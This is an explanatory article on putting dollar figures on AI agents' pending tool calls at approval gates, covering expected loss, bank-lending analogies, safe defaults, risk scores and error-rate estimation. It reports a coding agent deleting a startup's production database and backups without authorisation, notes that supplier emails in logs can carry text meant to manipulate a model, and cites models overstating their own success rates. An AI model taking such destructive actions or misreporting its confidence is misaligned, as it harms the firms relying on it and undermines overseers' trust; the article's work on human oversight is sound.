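# Dollar estimates of the risk in AI agents' pending decisions

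## Pending agent decisions and why firms price them

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions for its user as well as answering questions. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services. Companies give agents work such as issuing refunds, paying suppliers and changing databases. A software step called an approval gate can stop each of these actions from taking effect until a rule or a person lets it through. While the action waits, it is called a pending decision.

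While a decision is pending, an organisation can assign it a dollar amount, called an exposure figure, that estimates how much money the organisation stands to lose. The figure helps the organisation decide whether a person should review the decision and, when many are waiting, which one to review first. Most public descriptions of approval gates come from vendors' documentation and design papers, which explain how the makers intend the software to work but do not record money lost or saved.

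### One supplier payment, from proposal to effect

Suppose a packaging supplier emails an $8,600 invoice to a firm that has an agent in its accounting system. ITWeb's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026) describes one such agent on the market, Microsoft's Payables Agent, which reads the inbox, opens the documents, matches them against the firm's data and prepares the transaction for a person to approve. Microsoft's agent stops there and does not authorise payments. The agent in this example can also propose the payment itself.

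The agent acts through a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the tool might be "pay supplier", and the arguments would be the amount, the payee, the bank account and the invoice number. The language model only writes the request, and ordinary software carries it out. The approval gate comes between these two steps.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how the company's agent toolkit handles a tool call that needs approval. Instead of running the tool, the software records an interruption and gives the firm's application the pending call and a saved copy of the agent's state. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the same run resumes from the saved state, even if hours have passed. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design in which the agent continues with other tasks in the meantime, so one held payment does not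 stop the rest of its work. The agent can therefore add more pending decisions while the first is still waiting.

For sensitive security work, OpenAI advises that software "fail closed" if nobody answers, treating silence as a refusal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also allows for a safe default, a fixed and less risky action that the software takes instead. For the packaging invoice, the default could be to save the payment as a draft.

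The payment takes effect when the bank receives an instruction that it will act on. Before then, the firm can correct a mistake by cancelling the draft, though this may annoy the supplier. Afterward, the firm has to get the money back from whoever now holds it, and may not recover all of it. The possible loss therefore jumps when the bank receives the instruction, so a check is most useful just before then. If the accounting system collects approved payments and releases them to the bank at 5:00, a warning at 4:55 can still save the whole $8,600, while a warning at 5:05 can only prompt the firm to start trying to recover it.

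The late check is still useful after an earlier approval. PYMNTS's *What the Treasury and SEC Can Teach CFOs About Fraud* (2026) points out that a payment can pass every internal approval and still go to the wrong recipient. Its example is a supplier's urgent request to change bank details, where the email looks authentic and the invoice matches a real purchase order. The packaging invoice could be the same kind of fraud, in which case the purchase was rightly approved but the money would go to a thief.

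An email becomes final when the agent sends it, and a deletion when the agent runs the command, unless someone can restore the data from a copy the system keeps. An action's reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost people can undo it.

### What information reaches the gate

A pending tool call includes at least the tool's name and its arguments. In the agent toolkit from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a firm can run its own code before each tool call. That code receives the name, the arguments and a session identifier, and it can allow the call, block it, refer it to a person or change its arguments. According to Anthropic's specification, the code also receives the location of the conversation log and the agent's working folder. The log matters because a call that looks fine in isolation may have little to do with what the user asked for.

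*SAFETY SENTRY*, a 2026 paper on when an agent should act, ask or refuse, describes a reviewer that receives the user's task, the service in use, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed call, and sometimes a memory of the user's past preferences. Its reasons for asking a person include a missing critical detail, several objects that could each be the intended one, and authority that arrives second-hand, as it would in an email claiming that the finance director has already agreed.

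The gate also needs to check whose account the agent is using. OpenAI lists the calling identity, along with the target and the arguments, among the things to check before a sensitive security action. For a payment, the firm would want to know which login the agent is using and whether that login should be paying this supplier.

The state of the surrounding systems is harder to determine because most of it is not in the call. The arguments include a bank account number but don't show whether someone replaced it yesterday. To find that out, the gate has to query the supplier records, and it has to query the ledger to see whether the firm has already paid the invoice. Before a deletion, it would have to check whether a separate backup exists. A dollar estimate made without these lookups is based only on the wording of the request.

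Reviewers need the same background. In its guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, considers it a mistake to show them the proposed action without the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. But the agent's log also contains text written by outsiders, such as the supplier's email, which can include instructions meant to manipulate a language model. AWS therefore wants fixed rules to determine how risky an action is, though a language model may first give an opinion for the rules to re-check.

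### Why an approval covers one exact transaction

The arguments can change between the approval and the payment. If the approval is only "yes, pay the packaging supplier", the agent can still submit a different amount. This doesn't require bad intent, since a language model that writes the request again may write it differently.

PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI system and binding it to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that the agent cannot alter the transaction afterwards. They also apply an old rule of financial control, that no one person should be able to request, approve and execute the same payment. *Agent-First Tool API* describes a similar safeguard against later changes, in which the approval gate stores a snapshot of the tool name, the arguments and the records they refer to. After approval, the software executes from that snapshot.

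Payment law has required something similar of human payers for years. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, an EU rule that the United Kingdom kept in its own law, makes the payer's authentication code specific to one amount and one payee, and any change to either invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the named payees. The rule doesn't cover agents, but the same reasoning applies to them. PYMNTS's list adds the account to the amount and the payee, which matters in the bank-details fraud because the supplier's name stays the same while the money goes to a different account.

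An exposure figure also needs to be tied to the specific set of arguments it was estimated for. Some gates let the reviewer edit a call as well as approve or reject it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites the LangChain toolkit as an example. An edited call is best treated as a new pending decision with its own figure.

Many products also let a person give an approval that covers later calls. In the toolkit described in Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, a person can answer "trust", which approves the current call and applies the same decision for the rest of the session. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine work if each one covers a specific command, resource or pattern of arguments and the firm can revoke it. It advises against ever approving all future operations of a type, because that removes human oversight of all of them.

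Binding does not stop circumstances from changing while the agent's call is waiting, though. If a colleague pays the packaging invoice by hand during that time, the approved call will pay it a second time, even though every detail of the call is correct. The gate should check the ledger again just before releasing the call.

### Rules, dollar limits and tiers

The simplest control is a list of rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule can deny a tool call, require a person's approval or allow it. The software checks the rules in that order and applies the first match, so a rule that denies every command to a cloud provider also blocks a harmless command that lists files, even if a narrower rule allows it. The software, not the model, enforces the rules, so prompts cannot override them. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe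 a slightly different order, in which deny rules come first, then allow rules, and a person decides whatever remains.

A fixed dollar limit checks a single argument, the payment amount. Payments under the limit go through, and larger ones go to a person. Firms had such limits long before agents, in the approval matrix that sets who may sign for how much. ITWeb advises finance leaders to map that matrix onto the documents their agents prepare. Such a limit takes a few lines of code. In the vendor tutorial *Human-in-the-Loop Tools for the Agent SDK*, Rogers builds a payment tool that inspects each call, handles routine ones itself and pauses for a person when the stakes are high.

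Tiers sort actions by kind. Huang and Zhou sort them by whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it does if it is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and the AWS guidance both use similar ranked tiers, but they assign actions to them differently.

| Proposed action | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Read a record | Runs without approval | Runs without approval |
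| Make a small change, such as editing a file | Runs; the user gets a notice and can undo it | One reviewer approves first |
| Send an email outside the firm | Runs; the user gets a notice | Stricter approval first |
| Send money | Waits for explicit approval | Stricter approval first |
| Delete data | Waits for explicit approval | Stricter approval first |

In the email row, the guide treats a sent email as recoverable, but one containing a customer list may not be. Under the guide's middle tier, people hear of an action only after it has happened, so there is no pending decision left to price. Both schemes also put all payments in a single tier, whether they are for $40 or $400,000.

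### Where a fixed dollar limit goes wrong

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Press accounts rely largely on what the company's founder, Jer Crane, said publicly. According to *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that it thought belonged to the test environment. The deletion took one call to the cloud provider, Railway, which didn't ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume.

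Some rental firms could find no booking for customers who turned up to collect cars. Crane spent hours with his clients rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Jacobs reported that about three months of data, everything since the last usable backup, was permanently lost, but Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reported that PocketOS recovered its data two days later. Even if the data was recovered, the firm and its clients had a weekend of disruption and a lot of manual work.

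No dollar limit could have stopped this call, because its face value, the sum of money written in the action itself, was zero.

A deny rule against deletion helps, but it can block harmless deletions and miss harmful ones. The worked example in Anthropic's hooks reference blocks a short command that wipes a folder of temporary build files, which a developer can normally regenerate in minutes. A rule that looks for that command would not have matched the PocketOS deletion, which went through the cloud provider's interface.

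A dollar limit can also send low-risk payments to review. Suppose the firm with the packaging invoice also pays $240,000 in rent every month, to the same landlord and account, under a three-year-old contract. A $10,000 limit sends each rent payment to a reviewer, who has found nothing wrong the previous 36 times. If the firm did pay twice by mistake, it could probably hold back the next month's rent. The $8,600 packaging payment falls under the limit and goes through without review, even though the bank details are new.

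### More decisions than people can read

In theory, reviewing everything would catch both cases, and many products come close to doing that. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveys 15 systems, most of which prompt the user at every command or every outside call. But few people are available to do the reviewing. Garner Health has nearly 750 employees and an accounting team of four. Its finance chief told The Daily Upside, in *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, that Claude now produces work ranging from bank reconciliations to the monthly close.

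AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals, and Huang and Zhou write of "approval fatigue", in which users click approve by reflex. Both draw on design experience, not measurements, but the habit is easy to understand when nearly everything in the queue is fine. In an example from outside AI agents, PYMNTS reports that the US Treasury screened more than 1.1 billion federal payments in fiscal 2026 and stopped roughly 13,500 that would have gone to ineligible people, or about one in 81,000. That ratio does not carry over to company payments, because it counts only the payments that the screening caught and because suppliers are not benefit recipients. Still, a reviewer is unlikely to stay alert through thousands of good payments to find one bad one.

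*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests two ways to reduce the number of approval prompts. One is to group related actions, such as putting five file changes in one request. The other is to track which types of action users always approve and consider letting those run automatically. The second is risky, because a reviewer who has stopped reading the requests also approves every one.

Firms can also choose by price, which puts a deletion, a refund and a rent payment on the same scale. The price is the decision's expected loss, calculated by multiplying the probability of error by the loss if wrong. The probability of error is the chance that the decision is wrong, so at 2 per cent, about two in a hundred decisions like it will be wrong. The loss if wrong is the average cost of such a mistake, including repairs and minus whatever the firm recovers. A command with no dollar amount in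 it can have a much higher expected loss than a $240,000 rent payment.

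## What a dollar exposure figure can mean

Expected loss is only one of the dollar amounts that people call exposure. For the same pending payment, one person could correctly report $60,000, the size of the payment, and another $720, the amount the firm would lose on average by letting it through.

### Four decisions and their figures

The queue in this example is invented, as are its probabilities and costs. An agent has proposed four actions, all waiting at the approval gate. Decision A is a $400 refund. Decision B is a $60,000 payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed. Decision C deletes a database table. Decision D is an email that concedes contract terms to a customer.

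Software can read the face value straight from the call without estimating anything. A's face value is $400, B's is $60,000, and C and D have none.

The worst-case loss is the largest loss the decision could plausibly cause. For B it is $60,000, if the money goes to a thief and the firm recovers none of it. (The firm would then have to pay the real supplier as well, but it owed that money anyway.) For C it is $150,000, the cost of losing the table for good. The figure depends heavily on what counts as plausible. A firm that counted every conceivable outcome, such as a lawsuit over a wrong refund, would put an enormous figure on all four decisions. The worst case for D depends on the contract, which someone would have to read.

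The loss if wrong allows for recovery and repair. The firm expects to recover 40 per cent of a misdirected payment, so the figure for B is $36,000. For C, the firm can restore the table from a backup nine times in ten, at a cost of $5,000. Otherwise it loses $150,000. The average loss is 0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $150,000, or $19,500, although no single deletion would cost that amount.

Multiplying the loss if wrong by the probability of error gives the expected loss.

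| Decision | Face value | Worst-case loss | Loss if wrong | Probability of error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refund | $400 | $400 | $400 | 10% | $40 |
| B: payment to changed bank details | $60,000 | $60,000 | $36,000 | 2% | $720 |
| C: deletion of a database table | None | $150,000 | $19,500 | 4% | $780 |
| D: email conceding contract terms | None | Depends on the contract | $8,000 | 5% | $400 |

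B is the only item in the queue with a large face value, and C has no face value. But C's expected loss is slightly higher than B's, and the email's expected loss is ten times the refund's.

An expected loss is an average over many similar decisions, and it is a poor guide to how any one of them will turn out. C has a 96 per cent chance of costing nothing, a 3.6 per cent chance of costing $5,000 and a 0.4 per cent chance of costing $150,000. The possible $150,000 loss accounts for $600 of C's $780 expected loss.

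The probability and the loss also have to refer to the same kind of mistake. The 2 per cent for B is the chance that the new account belongs to a thief, and $36,000 is the average loss from that fraud. If someone widens "wrong" to include small overpayments and raises the probability to 5 per cent, but keeps the $36,000, the expected loss becomes $1,800. That is far too high, because most of the added mistakes cost little.

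### The same sum in bank lending

Banks use the same multiplication for loans. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), a guide from the body that sets international standards for bank supervision, gives it as EL = PD × EAD × LGD. EL is the expected loss. PD, the probability of default, is the average share of borrowers with a given credit rating who default within a year. EAD, the exposure at default, is the amount the borrower will owe at the time of default. LGD, the loss given default, is the percentage of that amount the bank will not get back. Decision B fits the formula directly, with an expected loss of 2 per cent × $60,000 × 60 per cent = $720.

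The Basel Committee defines exposure at default as what the borrower owes today plus what it will probably draw from an open credit line before defaulting. Suppose a manufacturer has drawn $400,000 of an unsecured $1 million line and may well draw more if it runs short of cash. According to *The Tower of Basel III*, a summary of the newer rules by the advisory firm Grant Thornton, the standard conversion factor is 40 per cent for most undrawn commitments and 10 per cent for those the bank can cancel unconditionally. At 40 per cent, the manufacturer's unused $600,000 adds $240,000, and the exposure is $640,000.

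For banks without their own estimates, the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (the text taking effect in November 2028) sets the loss rate on senior unsecured loans to ordinary companies at 40 per cent. With a 2 per cent probability of default, the expected loss on the manufacturer's line is $5,120. Counting only the drawn money would give $3,200.

An agent with a standing approval is like a borrower with an open line of credit. If a reviewer answers "trust" to refund A, which lets the agent issue more refunds for the rest of the session, the exposure from that answer includes the later refunds. Thirty more like A would raise the expected loss from $40 to $1,240. Decision D is similar, since a price concession costs more with every order the customer places under the new terms.

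The banking precedent is less helpful for estimating how likely an error is. A bank can count past defaults among borrowers with the same rating, while a firm that recently deployed its agent may have only a handful of recorded errors. Except for loans to governments, the Basel Committee requires banks to use a probability of default of at least 0.05 per cent for the borrowers this part of the rules covers. This rule would still be worth copying for agents, because a similar floor would stop a firm from estimating the risk of a type of mistake at zero merely because it hasn't happened yet.

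The Basel Committee describes the worst case for a bank as losing its entire loan portfolio in one year, and considers it inefficient to hold capital against something so unlikely. Banks cover expected losses through their prices and provisions, and hold capital for losses well above the average. A gate based only on worst-case loss would be similarly inefficient, because it would send almost every database command to a person.

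### When holding the action also costs money

Stopping an action can cause a loss too. If the gate holds B, the supplier is still waiting for its money.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, therefore compares each action with its safe default, the less risky step that the software takes instead. In simplified notation:

*C* = *L*(action) − *L*(safe default)

Here *L* is the loss that follows if the software takes that step. The difference *C* is the loss relative to the safe default.

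Suppose B's invoice is due today and the supplier charges $300 for late payment. The safe default is to save the payment as a draft until someone phones the supplier tomorrow to confirm the account. This prevents the fraud but costs $300 for certain. On average, paying now loses $720 − $300 = $420 more than holding the payment. If the late fee were $900, the difference would be −$180, and paying now would lose less on average.

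*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), a theoretical paper with no data, turns this comparison into a charge that the agent's operator pays for each action. Chen sets negative results to zero, so an operator earns no credit for an action that reduces risk. The charge also replaces the plain averages in the example above with a measure that gives extra weight to large losses. Chen's standard choice is the entropic measure, (1/γ) × log of the average of exp(γ × loss), where a higher γ means more caution. With γ set at 1/100,000 per dollar, a value chosen here only for illustration, the figure for C rises from $780 to about $1,565, mostly because of the one-in-250 chance of losing $150,000. Chen then charges a cautious estimate of the result against a fixed reserve budget.

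Any dollar exposure figure depends on the choice of safe default. Chen requires the contract to fix the default in advance, because an operator who could choose it afterwards would pick one nearly as risky as the action to make the difference look small. Chen's own default for email is to save a draft in the foundations paper, but to refer the message to a person in *Insuring Every Action*. For decision D, the firm may lose nothing if a person answers within ten minutes, but it could lose the customer if nobody opens the draft.

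The figure can also be zero for an action that loses money. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen treats making a payment or refund below a contractual cap as the safe default, so the charge for it is zero. With a cap of $500, refund A would have a relative loss of zero and still lose $40 on average. A firm that wants to know what its small refunds cost has to record the expected loss as well.

### Closing a fraud alert

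In another invented example, a bank's monitoring software has held a customer's $25,000 transfer and raised a fraud alert. An agent investigates and proposes closing the alert, which would release the transfer.

The call contains an alert number and a new status, "closed", so its face value is zero. The worst-case loss is at least $25,000, and more if a thief controls the account and the closed alert makes the software less likely to stop the next transfer. If the agent is wrong 3 per cent of the time and the bank then loses $20,000 on average, the expected loss is $600. Keeping the alert open also costs money, because most held transfers are genuine and their owners will phone to complain. If that costs the bank $10 per genuine transfer, the expected loss from closing the alert is about $590 more than from keeping it open.

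A gate cannot calculate any of this from the call alone. It has to use the alert number to look up the transfer, then determine who would bear the loss.

Chen's classification rules define an amount of economic exposure only for actions that commit or transfer money, so software that applies them could easily overlook money at risk. Chen lists overriding a fraud hold among the high-value monetary actions, which seems right, but the software can classify it that way only if whoever describes the tool recognises that it releases money. If they describe it as an edit to a status field, which anyone can change back, the rules class it as an ordinary reversible change. The bank can reopen the alert the next morning, but the $25,000 may be gone by then.

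### Money at risk before anyone can check the result

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses exposure in a different sense. There it means the money or financial authority that a user who hires an agent from an outside provider has to hand over before anyone can verify the result. The paper proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding, releasing and refunding money for each job.

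The standard divides jobs into two kinds. In a fee-only job, such as making a slide deck, the user hands over only the provider's fee. An escrow account holds the fee until an evaluator accepts the work, and returns it to the user if the work fails. In a fund-involving job, such as trading or exchanging currency, the agent also needs the user's own money before it can start. Escrow on the fee does not protect that money, so the standard adds an optional underwriter, who charges a premium and promises to reimburse the user for certain failures. The underwriter may also require the provider to deposit collateral, which the provider can lose if the job goes wrong.

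The paper describes a user, Andy, whose assistant hires an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The provider asks for a $2 fee, which Andy's side places in escrow. The underwriter quotes a premium of 20 cents and asks the provider for $1 of collateral. Once Andy has paid the premium and the provider has deposited the collateral, the software can release the $10, but only if the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter approve. If the underwriter declines the job, or one side rejects the terms, the job ends unless Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk himself.

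Afterwards, an evaluator checks the bank receipt against the signed agreement. If the exchange went through correctly, the provider receives the fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back, the provider may forfeit the collateral, and the underwriter pays Andy's claim up to the agreed limit.

The exposure in this example is $10, the same as the face value. For other jobs, the money handed over can be a poor guide to the possible loss. Hua and colleagues class tax filing as fee-only because the user risks only the fee in advance. Yet their introduction lists penalties, audits and legal disputes among the possible results of a wrong filing, any of which could cost far more than the fee. Sorting jobs by who holds the money makes sense for designing escrow, but it would put tax returns in the same group as slide decks.

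To test the design, Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with a simple pricing rule. The collateral is a share of the user's money that rises with the estimated chance of failure. The premium is that chance multiplied by the money the collateral does not cover, plus a markup for the underwriter's costs and profit. For decision B, under one of the collateral settings they tried, the rule gives about $8,500 in collateral and a premium of about $1,030 before any markup. The premium is more than B's expected loss of $720 because, in the simulation, a failed job loses the user's entire payment, whereas the firm in the example expects to recover 40 per cent.

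With no markup, users chose cover for 44.6 per cent of transactions, and their average losses were 61 per cent lower than without an underwriter. The underwriter ended with a deficit of $1,412 because its premiums only matched its average losses, leaving no reserve to cover higher losses. Doubling the premium reduced uptake to 12.6 per cent, and users' average losses were then only 24 per cent lower than without an underwriter. The underwriter stayed solvent at every markup of 10 per cent or more that the team tried.

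According to the paper, the simulation is not meant to match real failure rates. Its jobs had a 15 per cent chance of failing on average. Its measure of user losses also leaves out the premiums, so users gained less overall than the 61 per cent figure suggests.

The results were also sensitive to the underwriter's estimates. When it missed every risk, cover was free, users chose it for 82 per cent of transactions, and the deficit grew to $67,483.

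The Agentic Risk Standard does not prescribe how to make those estimates. Hua and colleagues deliberately left the loss model open, because the right one depends on the job and on what could go wrong, and a firm can supply its own. This makes the standard usable for many kinds of work, but a firm adopting it for decision B would still have to estimate the 2 per cent and the $36,000 itself. Hua and colleagues accept this and call risk modelling the bottleneck. They add that some harms, including defamation, loss of privacy and psychological harm, have no agreed measure in money.

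### Dollars or scores

Some frameworks avoid the problem of putting a price on harm by using scores without units. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, calculate what they call a gamma score. A language model, sometimes with a person's help, rates an action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy, fairness and human oversight, in each context that applies. The score for one action is:

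γ = Σ (dimension weight × Σ (context weight × rating))

The inner sum averages the ratings for one dimension across its contexts, and the outer sum adds these averages, weighted by each dimension's importance. Dividing by the total of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 puts the result on a 0 to 100 scale. Under the paper's sample thresholds, the software approves an action that scores below 30 and sends one that scores above 60 to a person. Actions that score in between need other safeguards.

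Suppose decision B rates 0.9 for financial loss, 0.2 for privacy and 0.1 for fairness, with equal weights. Its score is 40. Adding two dimensions on which the payment is harmless lowers the score to 24, which is low enough for automatic approval, even though the chance of fraud hasn't changed. Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate the variance, to flag actions with one bad rating among many good ones, but a gate that applied only the sample thresholds would still approve the payment.

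In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) rate whole agents. They multiply an impact rating from 1 to 10 by an autonomy rating from 1 to 5, then blend the product with a score for the agent's tools to get a final score of at most 38. In their simulated inventory of 17 agents, one that directs trades scores 35.2 and one that indexes documents scores 9.2. Such a score can help a bank decide which agents to test most thoroughly, but it is the same whether an agent is about to issue a $400 refund or make a $60,000 payment.

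Multiplying ratings is also harder to justify than multiplying a probability by a cost. An agent with an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 1 gets the same product as one with an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 4. This would make sense if an impact of 8 meant four times the harm of an impact of 2, but the scale isn't defined that way. An impact of 5 means that a person acts on the agent's recommendations, and 10 means that the agent directly controls trades or credit decisions, but nobody has established that the second is twice as bad.

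Dollar estimates do have this property. A loss of $8,000 is four times a loss of $2,000, and a firm can add losses from different kinds of action. The expected losses in the invented queue add up to $1,940, and that total is correct even if the four mistakes would share a cause. Reviewers' time also costs money, so the firm can compare the cost of a review with the loss it might prevent. If the firm keeps records, it can later compare its estimates with the money it actually lost, whereas it would have no recorded quantity to compare with a gamma score of 40.

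The usual objection to dollar figures is false precision. C's expected loss of $780 rests on a guess that one restore in ten will fail. If the true rate is one in 20, the loss falls to $490, well below B's $720. If it is one in five, the loss rises to $1,360. A reader who sees only "$780" and "$720" may conclude that the deletion is riskier, but the estimates are too rough to support that. Scores also rest on guesses, but people are less likely to mistake a 40 out of 100 for a measurement.

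Dollar estimates also tend to make people overlook harms that have no price. If decision D revealed a customer's medical condition, the firm could estimate its own legal costs, and someone would probably treat those as the whole harm.

For refunds, payments and lost data, the objection is mainly a reason to show a range. "$500 to $1,400, mostly depending on the backup" is more useful to a reviewer than "$780" or "high", because the reviewer can also see what to check. Harms without a sensible price are better described in words next to the figure, with a rule that sends those decisions to a person whatever the dollar amount.

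### One decision or a year of them

A firm may also want to know how much an agent could cost it over a year. Chen prices one tool call at a time and contrasts this with cyber-insurance models, which look at a whole firm over a period.

The two kinds of figure can rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that issues 20,000 refunds like A in a year has an expected loss of $800,000, although no single refund can lose more than $400. An agent that deletes ten tables like C in a year has an expected loss of $7,800, but any one deletion could cost $150,000.

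The annual figure is useful for setting a budget, buying insurance or deciding whether to run the agent. It is of little use at the approval gate, because dividing $800,000 by 20,000 refunds gives $40 for each one, whether or not the customer is owed a refund. An agent that takes on twice as many refunds also has twice the annual exposure, even if its judgement is as good as before. The figure should be labelled as counting losses before or after human review. Otherwise, a firm that already stops half of its wrong refunds would budget for $800,000 and lose $400,000.

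## Estimating the chance that a decision is wrong

In the invented queue, decision B, the $60,000 payment to changed bank details, had a 2 per cent probability of error. If the true figure is 4 per cent, B's expected loss doubles to $1,440. Before a firm can estimate the probability, it has to define "wrong", because a decision can pass one test and fail another.

### What counts as wrong

In the earlier example of the packaging supplier's $8,600 invoice, a manager tells the agent to pay it, and the agent proposes sending the full amount to the supplier's real account. This matches the manager's intent, and it fits the facts if the invoice is genuine and the boxes arrived. But company policy may require the warehouse to confirm the delivery in writing first, and if it hasn't, the payment violates that policy. If a colleague has since paid the invoice by hand, the payment is also wrong given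 the state of the ledger at execution.

τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs that include refunds and cancellations, counts a job as a success if the database ends up in the right state. An agent that refunds the correct amount without checking the customer's identity therefore still passes. To catch such failures, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had a language model search the logs for skipped identity checks, wrong amounts, unauthorised changes and improper exceptions to policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

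*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a result is reliable only if every action leading to it was permitted. Under this definition, a correct invoice audit is unreliable if the agent opened files its user had no right to see in order to produce it.

A single strict definition of a wrong decision can make a dollar estimate misleading. The missing warehouse note may cost nothing, while paying twice could cost $8,600. A firm would do better to record which test each decision failed and estimate a separate probability of failing each test.

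The record can also be wrong. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On these, the agents' confidence matched their results better, because some correct work was no longer marked wrong against a faulty answer key. A firm that logs every disputed refund as an agent error would distort its own record in the same way.

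### Past errors in similar decisions

The simplest estimate is the share of similar past decisions that were wrong. Suppose the firm's agent has proposed 10,000 supplier payments and 20 were wrong, a rate of 0.2 per cent. That rate is too low for decision B, because most of those payments went to accounts the firm had used for years. A better comparison group is payments with the feature that makes an error likely here, a recent change of bank details. If 100 of the payments followed such a change and three of those were wrong, the rate is 3 per cent. The firm could narrow the group further, to payments above $50,000 with details changed in the past week, but it might find only two cases, too few for a reliable estimate.

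A common compromise is to blend a narrow group with a broad one:

blended rate = (errors in the narrow group + *k* × broad rate) ÷ (decisions in the narrow group + *k*)

Here *k* is the weight given to the broad rate, measured in decisions. With *k* at 50, the rate for B is (3 + 50 × 0.002) ÷ 150, or about 2 per cent. As the narrow group grows, its own record counts for more. The firm can choose *k* by checking which value would have best predicted later errors in its old data.

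*Agent-First Tool API* blends with fixed weights instead. It adds 0.3 times a score set by the tool's author to 0.7 times the tool's recent success rate. A tool that its author scored at 0.9 but that recently succeeded 60 per cent of the time gets 0.69. The formula gives the recent record the same weight whether it covers ten calls or ten thousand. In a check on 20 tasks, tools scoring above 0.8 succeeded 91 per cent of the time and those below 0.6 only 48 per cent, but 20 tasks are too few to estimate either rate precisely. Using one score per tool also makes the comparison group very broad, since the monthly rent and decision B would get the same score.

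### Errors that have not happened yet

If an agent with no recorded errors has a true error rate of *p*, the chance of *n* independent decisions all being right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 100 error-free decisions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. The firm would need about 3,000 error-free decisions to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, and 6,000 to show that it is below the 0.05 per cent floor that banks use. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* for *n* decisions, so the firm would need about 4,700 decisions to show a rate below 0.1 per cent.

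Few firms see that many changes of bank details. A firm that handled 40 in a year without an error can only say that its error rate is probably below 7.5 per cent. B's loss if wrong is $36,000, so the upper bound on its expected loss is $2,700. A firm that used this bound as its best guess would overestimate the risk of every rare type of decision and send them all to review. Adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct decision to the record gives a more moderate error rate of 1 in 42 and an expected loss of about $860, which the reviewer can use alongside the upper bound.

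The 3/*n* rule assumes that the decisions are independent. If 3,000 refunds all relied on the same price list, one mistake in the list could make them all wrong, so they provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent decisions. Repeated runs of a benchmark task are not independent either. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of the 26 airline tasks five times, but the 130 runs still cover only 26 situations. An agent that got all 26 right could have an error rate of 11 per cent, so a test of this size cannot confirm a figure like B's 2 per cent.

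Someone also has to have checked a decision and found it right before it counts as "clean". The record looks better than it is if it counts unnoticed errors as clean or leaves out errors that reviewers stopped.

### Asking the model how sure it is

An agent with no track record can still give a probability. In the main experiments of *Last Step Matters* (2026), the last field of each tool call contains the model's confidence, so an approval gate would receive it along with the other arguments. But this confidence is an estimate of the chance that the model will reach the right final answer, not the chance that this particular call is right.

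Much of the research compares an agent's confidence with the failure of whole tasks rather than single decisions. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) does this because its benchmark, τ²-bench, has no labels for single turns. This is a limitation because, as *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out, one failed step can ruin a task regardless of how confident the agent was at the others.

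Models have often been far too confident that a whole task was done correctly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A second copy of each model then read the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Ranking score (AUROC) |
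|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. With only 100 tasks, none of the three scores is clearly better than random guessing. The models overstated their chances of success, and their estimates barely helped identify the code that would fail.

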